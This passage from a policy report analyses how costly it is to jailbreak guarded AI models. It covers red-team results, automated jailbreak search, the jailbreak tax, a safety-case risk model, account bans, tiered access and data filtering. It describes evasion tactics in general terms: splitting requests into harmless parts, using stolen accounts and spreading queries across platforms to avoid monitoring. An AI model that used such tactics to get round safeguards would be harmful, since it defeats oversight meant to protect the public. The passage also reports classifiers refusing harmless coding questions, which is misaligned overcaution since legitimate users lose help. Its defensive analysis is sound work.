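The failure of the 500 expert-built attacks is harder to quantify because they weren't a random sample, so the usual formula doesn't apply. It may still be the more impressive result, since 385 of the same attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok.

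None of this covers attacks from outside the pool. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out adaptive attacks. They note that these can work especially well against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress, but take considerably more resources to run. They therefore present their test as a minimum standard, which a model can pass without being secure.

The test also doesn't measure false positives. Every request in it was harmful, so a platform that refused everything would have got a perfect score. Claude Fable 5 was far from that, but some of its robustness came from an unusually large safety margin, which also blocked some of its users' harmless requests.

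### Two verdicts on GPT-5.6 Sol

AISI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, with what looks like the opposite result. According to the security vendor Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. These worked on long tasks in which the model uses software tools to look for and exploit flaws, and they didn't appear to make it less capable. OpenAI reproduced the attacks AISI reported and took measures against them before the release, but AISI expected further red-teaming to turn up similar ones.

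The two organisations were doing quite different things:

| | AISI | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Several rounds before the launch | The week of July 13, 2026, after the launch |
| Access | Early access by agreement with OpenAI | The interface that paying developers use |
| Attack | Experts developing new jailbreaks | 1,500 fixed combinations of mostly public techniques |
| Task | Long cyber tasks with software tools | Written answers on five kinds of danger, including cyber |
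| Result | Universal jailbreaks in every round | No universal jailbreaks |

Both results can be right. The attackers are the most likely explanation for most of the difference. FAR.AI tried known techniques in new combinations, while AISI's experts could invent new techniques, see how the model reacted and improve them. OpenAI's countermeasures may also have made the released version stronger than the ones AISI attacked, and GPT-5.6 Sol may be easier to mislead over a long task than in a single answer.

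Tests of GPT-5.5 support that reading because their results disagree in the same way. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a jailbreak that drew forbidden content from the model on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. This took them six hours, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, from the news site Yellow. FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on the same model and found none that worked across the cyber category. OpenAI produced a fix for the AISI jailbreak, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether it worked.

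Fixes could explain part of the disagreement over both models, but not all of it, because AISI kept finding new jailbreaks from one round to the next.

At an assumed $300 an hour, six hours of an expert's time costs $1,800, about an eighth of FAR.AI's lower limit of $14,200. The cost of breaking a well-defended model therefore depends on the attacker's skill. Someone with only public techniques and a program to combine them might spend $14,200 and still fail, while someone with AISI's skills could finish within a day. Few criminals have those skills, but a state intelligence service could hire people who do.

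Another difficulty for the engineering view is that a guardrail that takes as long to break as last year's gives less protection if the model behind it can do more damage. OpenAI made its cyber safeguards much stricter for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5, and says that they block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity. AISI's experts still needed only hours for some of their jailbreaks, and a successful attacker now gets access to a more capable model. In OpenAI's account of AISI's capability tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in seven attempts out of ten, compared with two out of ten for GPT-5.5. AISI cautions that the simulated network was smaller and simpler than a real one, and that the result applies to poorly defended networks that the attacker has already entered.

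OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the model that "no single safeguard is sufficient against determined or adaptive misuse", and it combines the guardrails with account checks, monitoring and restricted access.

Disagreements like this will continue while each organisation tests in its own way. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, points out that there is no agreed method for judging whether safeguards work or for comparing them across models. GovAI wants companies to report results on shared tests, with separate figures for each kind of biological risk and for false positives. If the same rules had covered cyber, these reports would have exposed the gap between Gemini's biology and cyber safeguards without an outside investigation. A fixed test would still differ from an inventive attacker,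 because developers can prepare for a test once it is public.

### When AI systems do the searching

All the figures in hours are for work done by a person. If an AI system can do it instead, seven hours of expert time is no longer much of an obstacle, because a program can keep working without a break and an attacker can run many copies.

That change has already begun. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, it got past deployed classifiers 92% to 100% of the time, and the model lost almost none of its ability. Automated attacks of this general kind take more resources than fixed ones because they query the live system repeatedly, as Timm and colleagues explain. FAR.AI had the resources to run them for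 only a handful of requests, not across its whole test, but an attacker may need no more than that.

The loss of ability that jailbreaks cause used to give defenders some extra protection, as in the attacks on Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic studied. Zhu and colleagues compared 28 jailbreaks on five models and found that, on four of five benchmarks, the loss was smaller in more capable models, although difficult reasoning still suffered. Developers can't count on this protection in future.

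Defenders can automate their searches too, and they have far more money than most attackers. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It says it will keep searching while the model is in use. It also says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, takes measures against it and tests again. OpenAI has also trained a model called GPT-Red to invent new attacks, by having it practise against other models. GPT-Red is currently best at prompt injection.

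A simple calculation shows when a bigger budget is enough. Suppose the developer and the attackers use the same automated search. The developer searches for D hours and fixes every weakness it finds, and then all the attackers together search for A hours. If the search comes across a particular weakness at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance that the developer misses it and the attackers then find it is

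e^(−λD) × (1 − e^(−λA))

The danger is greatest for weaknesses with a moderate λ, because the developer almost certainly finds the easy ones (large λ) first and the attackers probably never find the very obscure ones (tiny λ). If the developer searches 100 times as long as the attackers, the chance that the developer misses a given weakness and the attackers find it is at most about one in 270. A model with a single weakness at that maximum would be fairly safe, but with 100 of them, the attackers would find at least one that the developer missed about 31% of the time.

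So a developer with a large enough budget can stay ahead of attackers who search the same way, provided that it can fix what it finds and the model doesn't have too many weaknesses. But if the attackers have a method that the developer hasn't thought of, the developer may never find a weakness that they find easily, even with its 100-fold advantage. AISI's results suggest that this happens in practice. A small team of people found universal jailbreaks in every round, despite OpenAI's 80 years of computing.

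Automation can also make an attacker easier to detect. Even at the highest success rate that FAR.AI's results allow for the strongest models, a search that tries each combination on eight requests would need about 2,700 requests to find one universal jailbreak, and nearly all of them would fail. A platform is more likely to notice thousands of blocked questions about nerve agents than 20 careful attempts by one person in an afternoon. How much this helps the platform depends on whether it looks for patterns across many requests, as OpenAI says it does, and on how easily an attacker can spread the work over many accounts. FAR.AI's prices don't include the cost of replacing banned accounts.

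Davies expects the contest to continue. Over two years, his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever the defenders improved, and he thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it" where determined attackers are concerned. The system that took his team seven hours to break might therefore take less time a year later, when attackers know more, unless its developer has kept improving the safeguards.

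How quickly developers can respond to a jailbreak depends partly on whether anyone tells them about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers who find one have no safe and reliable way to report it. Gleave runs FAR.AI, whose leaderboard gives two models perfect scores, but he still describes the safeguards on frontier models as "not robust".

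These guardrails only have to hold for a limited time, because the cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly and open-weight models catch up. AISI cites outside estimates that open-weight models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. It argues that strong safeguards can still be worth having because they create a delay, which it calls an "adaptation buffer", that defenders can use to repair software or prepare in other ways. A jailbreak that an expert finds in a day and reports to the company may shorten that delay very little, but if the finder keeps it secret and it works for six months, it could eliminate the delay entirely.

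## Does a more expensive attack prevent harm?

Making a jailbreak more expensive stops only the people who can't or won't pay the new price. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model. Of these, 900 can spend up to $100 each, 90 can spend up to $5,000 and 10 can spend up to $1 million. If a jailbreak costs $60, all 1,000 can afford it. At $278, FAR.AI's average for Gemini 3.1 Pro, only 100 can. At $14,200, FAR.AI's lower estimate for the strongest models, only 10 can.

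Raising the cost of the attack from $60 to $278 therefore stops 900 people. Raising it from $278 to $14,200, about 50 times as much, stops another 90. A further increase to $900,000 would stop nobody else.

The benefit of stopping 990 out of 1,000 attackers depends on which of them would have done the most damage. Suppose each attacker with $100 would cause $1,000 of damage, each with $5,000 would cause $50,000, and each with $1 million would cause $10 million. A price of $14,200 would then stop 99% of the attackers but prevent only about 5% of the damage. This may be realistic for organised crime, where money buys staff and equipment. But if the model supplies the missing skill, as people fear with biological weapons, somebody with $100 might be nearly as dangerous as somebody with $1 million. Stopping 99% of the attackers could then prevent almost 99% of the harm.

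### Ways around the price

Only the person who finds a jailbreak has to pay for the search. If one of the ten richest attackers publishes the method, all 1,000 can use it until the developer patches it. If each of the ten independently has a 10% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 65%.

The person who publishes a jailbreak may not intend any harm. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that many more people look for jailbreaks once a model is released, and that some who would never misuse the model themselves will share what they find.

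Attackers can also switch to a platform that is cheaper to break. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 for an average of $58. If that model is good enough for a particular attack, a guardrail that costs $14,200 to break on another model only makes the attacker switch platforms. Strong guardrails therefore prevent harm mainly when the model behind them can do something that less protected models can't.

That advantage doesn't last long, because open-weight models catch up. In cyber task measurements that AISI published in July 2026, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that the open models are much cheaper to run.

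The gap could widen again. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight developers will match the more recent jumps in ability in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI and its US counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, and AISI found that it trailed the leading American closed models. These tests also measured cyber ability, and the gap in biology may be different.

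Records of real misuse could in principle show how many attackers get past guardrails and how many go elsewhere, but each company has records only from its own platform. It might see an account stop sending requests after several are blocked. The user might have given up, opened another account or downloaded an open-weight model, which can be run without any company recording its use.

A report that a successful attack used AI doesn't by itself show that a guardrail failed. In December 2026, for example, Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* mentioned that some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had been down for days after an AI-powered hack. Investigators would have to establish which model the attackers used and whether it should have refused before the case could count as evidence about guardrails.

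Glukhov and colleagues argued that an attacker may not need a jailbreak if the task can be divided into parts that look harmless. Suppose a task has 20 such parts, and the guardrail blocks 2% of requests like these. The chance that all 20 get through at the first attempt is 0.98^20, or 67%, and the attacker can reword any that are blocked.

Splitting a task costs almost nothing, but it takes expertise. It probably helps an amateur with $100 least, because they usually can't afford to hire an expert, unlike an attacker with $1 million.

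OpenAI's monitoring now covers more context for high-risk users, but a person who asks only innocent-looking questions gives the company little reason to classify them as high-risk. They can also spread the questions across several companies' platforms, so that no company sees them all.

### Patches, bounties and bad answers

The harm from a published jailbreak depends on how long it keeps working. Suppose the 990 attackers who couldn't afford to search for it each start at a random time of year. About three of them will start while it still works if the developer patches it within a day, about 81 if the patch takes a month, and about 495 if it takes six months.

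Patching a jailbreak quickly helps most when the attacker needs the model for a long time. Somebody who needs its help every day for three months gains little from a jailbreak that stops working after a day. But if the attacker needs only one answer, even a patch on the same day may come too late.

Publishing a jailbreak also tells the developer about it. A small group that keeps one private may be able to use it for much longer, so private jailbreaks are harder to deal with. One remedy is a bug bounty, a payment to anyone who reports a weakness. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer goes further and buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price drops below what an amateur attacker might conceivably pay. It then adds them to the training data for the model and its classifiers, which it updates every 24 hours.

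The seller of a jailbreak can still sell copies to other people, so buying it is useful only because it leads to a patch. In the invented example, a finder who sold the jailbreak to all 990 poorer attackers for $50 each would make $49,500. A bounty of $15,000, the top reward in Anthropic's test of its prototype classifiers, is less than a third of that. The bounty might still be the better offer because it is legal and immediate, and black-market income stops as soon as anyone reports the jailbreak. An attacker who wants to use the jailbreak rather than sell it would weigh the bounty against what they expect to gain from the attack.

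The daily updates and black-market purchases are features of an imagined company, so they aren't evidence of how quickly real companies respond. A bounty also needs a reliable reporting channel, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave say is missing.

Some jailbreaks also damage the answers they obtain. This is hard to measure with questions about weapons, because grading the answers takes expertise, and outside researchers rarely have an unguarded version of the model for comparison. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions that have known answers. They instructed or trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models to refuse maths or biology questions, used eight kinds of jailbreak to get past the refusals, and marked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as

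(original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

Only questions that the model answered count towards the accuracy after the jailbreak, so a refusal doesn't increase the tax.

The medium-sized Llama model originally got 94% of a set of school maths problems right. The most damaging jailbreak reduced its accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. Other jailbreaks had almost no effect on accuracy, and how often a jailbreak worked was not clearly related to how much it damaged the answers.

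Nikolić and colleagues tested a commercial model's own guardrails by rewriting maths problems so that they seemed to be about bombs or drug trafficking. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 93% of these. The odd wording might have caused mistakes by itself, so the researchers compared accuracy with that on another version about unicorns and magic potions. Two of the jailbreaks got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

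A tax of 91% makes each correct answer about 11 times as expensive, which would turn a price of $278 into about $3,100.

Developers can't rely on the jailbreak tax, however, because attackers choose which jailbreak to use. Those skilled enough to compare several will pick one that barely reduces the model's performance. Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama models lost as much performance as smaller ones, but in Zhu and colleagues' later tests the more capable models generally lost less. The tax may now protect mainly against people who use the first jailbreak they find.

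### From red-team hours to expected harm

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to weigh all these forces together. One way is to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two forms. In an inability safety case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to do serious harm. In a control safety case, the developer accepts that the model is capable enough, and argues that the safeguards will prevent the harm.

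Clymer and colleagues, including Xander Davies and others at AISI, work through an example of the control form. Their argument covers "novices", people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The argument would cover 990 of the 1,000 attackers in the invented example, but not the ten with $1 million.

Experts on the threat write a set of requests that such a person would need to make. Paid red-teamers then try to get them answered. They can split requests into parts, take useful pieces from any number of conversations and use any jailbreak they find online. The developer scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from the unguarded model) and plots each red-teamer's progress against the time spent getting past safeguards. It doesn't ban their accounts during this test, but adds the time they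 would have lost to a ban.

The resulting curves show effort, which the developer converts into harm by estimating

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here R is the expected harm per year, a is the number of attempts per year, and D is the damage a successful attempt does. f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep working, and p(t) is their chance of success after working for time t. The integral is therefore attackers' average chance of success.

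The developer calculates R twice, once for a world without the model and once for a world with the guarded model. The difference is the model's uplift, measured as expected harm. Only p(t) changes between the two calculations.

To find p(t) for the guarded model, Clymer and colleagues assume that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would with an unguarded one, but take longer. If they make Q requests per day and need a total of E(r) days to get past the safeguards for r requests, then

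p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

In other words, the attacker reaches the same chance of success, but E(r) days later.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 novices a year each work for 100 days. Without an AI model, each day's work adds 0.01 percentage points to a novice's chance of success, which reaches 1%. With an unguarded model, each day adds 0.1 points and the chance reaches 10%. Each novice makes three requests for each day's work, so if the safeguards add one day per request, a day's progress takes four days. After 100 days, each novice has made as much progress as in 25 days with an unguarded model, and the chance of success is 2.5%.

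The expected number of successful attacks per year is 0.2 without the model, 2 with the unguarded model and 0.5 with the guarded one. The unguarded model therefore adds 1.8 a year, and the guarded one adds 0.3. If each successful attack does $1 billion of damage, the safeguards prevent $1.5 billion of expected harm a year, but the guarded model still adds $300 million.

If the safeguards added three days per request, a day's progress would take ten days and the chance of success would fall to 1%, the same as without the model. Stronger safeguards would not reduce that chance further, because the attackers would do better to work without the model.

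A universal jailbreak changes the result because attackers only have to find it once. If finding it takes 30 days and it then works on every request, they have 70 days left and a 7% chance of success. If somebody else has already published it, they lose no time and have the full 10% chance. The developer therefore needs to know how the effort grows as an attacker makes more requests, since the time taken to get the first answer could be the same whether or not the jailbreak is universal.

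Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level, because novices still needed time to do the work. A developer that improved the safeguards or restricted access within one month would act in time. However, Clymer and colleagues say the one-month limit is arbitrary. It would be too slow for an attack that takes only a few days, and they leave such attacks as an open problem.

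Most of the inputs to the calculation are expert estimates:

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| Damage per successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| How long attackers keep working | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success without the model | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success with the unguarded model | Expert judgement, informed by tests of the model's abilities |
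| Requests per day | Expert judgement, informed by the same tests |
| Time needed to get past safeguards | Red-team measurements, extended by a fitted curve |
| Time lost to account bans | A separate test, adjusted by experts for illegal methods |

The estimated risk is proportional to both the number of attempts and the damage per success, so if the experts underestimate each by a factor of ten, the true risk is 100 times the estimate. These errors don't change the proportion of added risk that the safeguards remove, which in the example is five-sixths whether there are 20 attempts a year or 2,000. A developer can therefore be more confident in that proportion than in the amount of risk that remains, but it needs to know the remaining amount to judge whether the model is safe enough to release.

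Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with very uncertain inputs, and admit that some of its assumptions are false. They think developers can compensate by making pessimistic choices, such as hiring red-teamers who are better at evading safeguards than most novices. This works less well for the effects of sharing jailbreaks, because the simulation assumes that publishing one doesn't change the number of attempts. An easy, widely known method might encourage people who would otherwise never have tried.

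### A more capable model needs a higher price

When a model can't help much with an attack, a weak guardrail may be enough. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) reports how quickly that can change. The models attacked Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had secured without deliberately leaving a route for an attacker. AISI had spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget.

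GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing, and that the fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, succeeded in every run it completed, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, the best model AISI had tested was Claude Mythos Preview, which had completed an easier and weakly defended simulation in only three of ten attempts.

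AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the $168 doesn't include the cost of getting past them. The test was also easier than a real attack in several respects. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. It had automated protection but no security team watching for intruders, some of its Windows security features were off, and it lacked recent updates. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended.

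On the other hand, AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could improve the results. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the test didn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

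The security company Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but didn't succeed against any that were fully hardened. It scored 52% on evasion tasks, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. If that score reflects how well it avoids detection in practice, a good security team could make a large difference.

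As models get better at breaking into networks, a guardrail has to cost more to break to make an attack unprofitable. For example, a hypothetical criminal gang expects to make $20,000 from each network it breaks into and spends $168 on computing per attempt. With an older model that succeeds 2% of the time, an attempt brings in $400 on average, or $232 after computing costs. A guardrail that costs $278 to break would make a single attempt unprofitable. With a newer model that succeeds 50% of the time, the gang makes an average of $9,832 per attempt after computing costs, so the guardrail would have to cost more than that to break.

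A jailbreak must cost even more to be unprofitable if the gang can reuse it. If it works for 100 attempts before the developer patches it, the gang can profitably spend up to $23,200 on a jailbreak for the older model and $983,200 on one for the newer model. Even without reuse, the newer model's guardrail must cost 42 times as much to break as the older model's. Vassilev's goal of making an exploit cost more than attackers can spend therefore gets harder to reach as models become more capable.

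OpenAI strengthened the guardrail when it released Astra. The share of requests the model answered in the company's cyber jailbreak tests fell from 41% to 8.5%, so an attacker choosing at random from those tests would need about five times as many attempts per success. This is a substantial improvement, but it would be far short of the 42-fold increase required in the gang's case.

Better defences outside the platform can lower the price at which breaking a guardrail stops being worthwhile. If companies secured their networks enough to cut the newer model's success rate from 50% to 5%, the gang would make only $832 per attempt after computing costs, and a guardrail that cost $1,000 to break would be enough to deter a single attempt. Haigh advises organisations to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, fix flaws within hours and replace anything they can't keep updated.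 He expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, and anyone who downloads one will be able to attack for little more than the cost of computing.

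## Which parts of the design could be changed?

A better classifier is only one way to make attacks harder. The case against public platforms also depends on four conditions: attempts take almost no money or effort, anyone is allowed to make them, the model contains dangerous knowledge, and it processes instructions and other people's text as one stream of words. Developers and researchers have tried to change all four, and each change has drawbacks.

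### Making attempts expensive

An attacker who makes 10,000 attempts leaves a long trail of blocked requests. If the platform closes the account partway through, the attacker has to get another one before carrying on. Let b be the chance that an attempt loses the account, and a the price of a new one. Each attempt then costs c as before, plus an average of b × a for replacement accounts. The attacker still needs 1/p attempts on average, so, leaving aside the price of the first account, the cost per success rises from c/p to

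(c + b·a)/p

Suppose an attempt costs $0.10 and works one time in 10,000, the platform bans the account after 2% of attempts, and a new account costs $50. Without bans, a success costs an average of $1,000. With bans, the attacker also loses about 200 accounts per success, which adds $10,000 and brings the total to $11,000. To raise the cost as much with a better classifier instead, the developer would have to reduce the success rate to one in 110,000, and would probably block many more harmless requests.

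Bans are much less effective against skilled people. If an expert charges $300 an hour and spends six minutes on each attempt, the attempt already costs $30 in time, so the extra dollar raises the cost by about 3%. An expert who needs only 20 attempts also has a 67% chance of never losing an account. Bans therefore work best against automated searches, where each attempt would otherwise cost a few cents.

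The platform can raise *a* by looking for accounts that share a payment card or network address, or that send nearly identical prompts, and closing them together. If every ban takes five of the attacker's accounts instead of one, the cost per success in the example rises to $51,000. But students at one university also share a network address and ask similar questions, so a careless rule could close hundreds of legitimate accounts at once.

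Attackers can lower *a* again by using stolen accounts. At $5 per account, the original $11,000 falls to $2,000. A stolen account may also have years of innocent use, which makes its new user look less suspicious.

An identity check lets a platform ban a person instead of an email address. Anthropic can ask users for a government document and a selfie, and doesn't accept photocopies, screenshots, digital driving licences or student cards. A banned attacker then needs somebody else's identity or verified account. OpenAI has tried to prevent attackers from using other people's accounts in its programme for cybersecurity workers. Individuals in the programme must sign in with a passkey or a physical security key, and OpenAI switches off passwords and text-message codes for their accounts, so a thief can't get in with a stolen password. But users who lose both their keys and their recovery codes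 may never get their accounts back.

Identity checks also create a new collection of sensitive records. A company called Persona collects and holds the documents and selfies for Anthropic. Its contract allows it to use them only for verification and preventing fraud, but someone who stole them could still misuse them. Some people also have good reasons to ask questions anonymously, for example about an illness or a violent partner.

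Monitoring has a similar conflict with privacy, because reviewers can't look for patterns in deleted conversations. By default, Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a planned alternative in which automated monitoring runs on records stored in the customer's own systems. Until that is ready, some vetted security customers may continue with existing agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data.

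The strictest limit on b is the harm to honest users. If a platform bans an account after 2% of blocked requests, a professional security tester who runs into 100 blocks a year has an 87% chance of losing the account in that time. Non-specialists run into blocks too. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, about new settings in git, the program most developers use to track changes to their code, and being told that the request appeared to violate the usage policy. Business Today (2026) lists repeated violations of that policy among Anthropic's grounds for a ban, so mistaken blocks could lead to a ban if they count as violations.

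A platform can reduce the damage by having a person review each case and by offering an appeal. Both take time, and meanwhile an attacker's account stays open or an honest customer's stays closed.

### Deciding who may enter

Tiered access adds a check on what people do for a living to the check on their identity. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, a programme that initially gave the model to roughly 50 organisations responsible for important software before anyone else could use it. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), these organisations had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was adding about 150 more organisations.

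The terms have since become more elaborate. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes an expanded Cyber Verification Program, launched in October, with three tiers that all include the company's most capable models but differ in how much the classifiers block. Glasswing members move to the Specialized Access tier. Anthropic says organisations on the enterprise or developer plans can apply for any tier, while customers on other paid plans and individuals, such as independent researchers and bug bounty hunters, can apply only for Defense Access. Applicants must describe their security work, prove their identity and attest that they have suitable security controls. Biologists have a separate programme.

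OpenAI has moved the same way. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that the company was putting less weight on restricting what its models can do and more on checking who uses them, and that it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. The programme is now called Daybreak. In November 2026 it worked like this:

| Level | Who can get it | What changes |
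|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Nothing: the usual safeguards apply |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but not on Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses, with rare exceptions | Fewer refusals on Astra as well, and access to models trained for cybersecurity |

Approved users may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and may not pass their access on to customers. An individual applicant must be an adult with a paid plan, a verified identity and a physical security key.

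OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complied with requests for advanced attack work at different access levels. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Blue removes the filters around the model but leaves its refusal training in place, so the refusal training evidently did nearly all the blocking for these requests. The test measures what each level permits, so it doesn't show how hard Sol is to jailbreak.

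The test results in the same announcement suggest that tiers do not keep all dangerous abilities away from the public. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks and in a test of finding new flaws. But Sol did better in the standard version of a harder attack-writing test and in a second test of finding and reporting flaws, though OpenAI thinks GPT-5.6-Cyber lost points in the latter for shorter reports. Much of what Daybreak Red adds is therefore permission to use abilities that the public model already has. At Anthropic the overlap is complete, because Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A person who fails the vetting can still try to jailbreak the public version, so this kind of tiered access does not make the public platform itself more secure. It does let the developer make the public guardrails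 very strict without stopping the defenders who most need the model.

Vetting also doesn't guarantee that approved users will behave well. As an invented example, suppose 200 organisations each give the model to 50 employees, and each employee has a one in 10,000 chance per year of misusing it or losing control of the account. The chance of at least one case in a year is 63%. That is a far smaller risk than letting in millions of strangers, but an intruder would have access to a model with most of its guardrails already off. This is presumably why both companies demand extra security from the people they admit.

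Many objections concern those without access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now compete on access to models as well. This gives two AI companies influence over which firms do well. OpenAI's criteria include an applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgement. Anthropic expects to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake.

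Independent researchers have the strongest complaint. They find many of the flaws that companies later fix, yet they can't apply for Daybreak Red. Daybreak Blue gives them fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but leaves the standard safeguards on its successors, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol, so they have to choose between a newer model and one that refuses less often. Criminals, meanwhile, can download an open-weight model without applying to anyone. The rules sort applicants partly by the size of the organisation behind them. The developers could defend this by pointing out that a business is easier to investigate and sue than a person with a new account.

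Anthropic has tried to get around this problem by sharing the model's work without giving access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the risk is highest when the user can steer the model directly. In Anthropic's Claude Security service, a customer selects a collection of code, Mythos scans it, and the customer gets back a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs. The customer never writes a prompt for Mythos, so they can't keep rewording a request. Other security companies are building Mythos into their products on similar terms. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits to help secure open-source software, whose volunteer maintainers often can't afford such tools.

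Of these arrangements, this one changes the public platform most, because users can no longer make whatever request they like, and the argument about repeated attempts depends on their being able to. It also removes most of what makes a general model useful. Users can't discuss a design with a scanner, and a trainee can't ask it to explain an unfamiliar attack. A list of unrepaired flaws is also valuable to attackers, so the service has to make sure that customers scan only their own code.

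### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can try to keep a public model from learning how to do dangerous things by filtering its training text. Kolter said that refusal training only covers over what the model has already learned. If the model had never learned how to do something dangerous, it would matter much less who used it or how often they tried.

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing documents that could help somebody make a biological weapon. They used a list of technical terms to find suspicious documents, then a classifier to select which of those to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about dangerous biology, and about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects.

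The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by further training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. An ordinary customer of a public platform can only send the model text and can't retrain it, so the test was harsher in this respect than a jailbreak.

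However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it in the prompt. This matters on real platforms because many public chatbots can search the web, so a model that never learned a fact may be able to look it up and explain it. Either the attacker or the model still has to come up with the right search terms, and the platform can filter the search results too. A very capable model might also deduce some of the missing steps from ordinary science. O'Brien and colleagues' models were much too small to show how often that would happen.

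In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested how the effect of filtering training data changes with model size. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens from the training text instead of whole documents. This reduced the models' medical ability as much as removing documents did, with less harm to their ability in other subjects. Filtering also worked better on larger models, a trend that favours defenders. The largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Even that filtered model was far smaller than a commercial one.

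Filtering a model's training data harms people who need the missing knowledge for good purposes. A model trained without information about dangerous viruses can't help somebody developing a vaccine against one, and changing a threshold or verifying the user's identity won't restore that information. Mistakes are also slow to correct. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier after finding it too strict, but a company that had filtered too much text would have to train the model itself further or start again.

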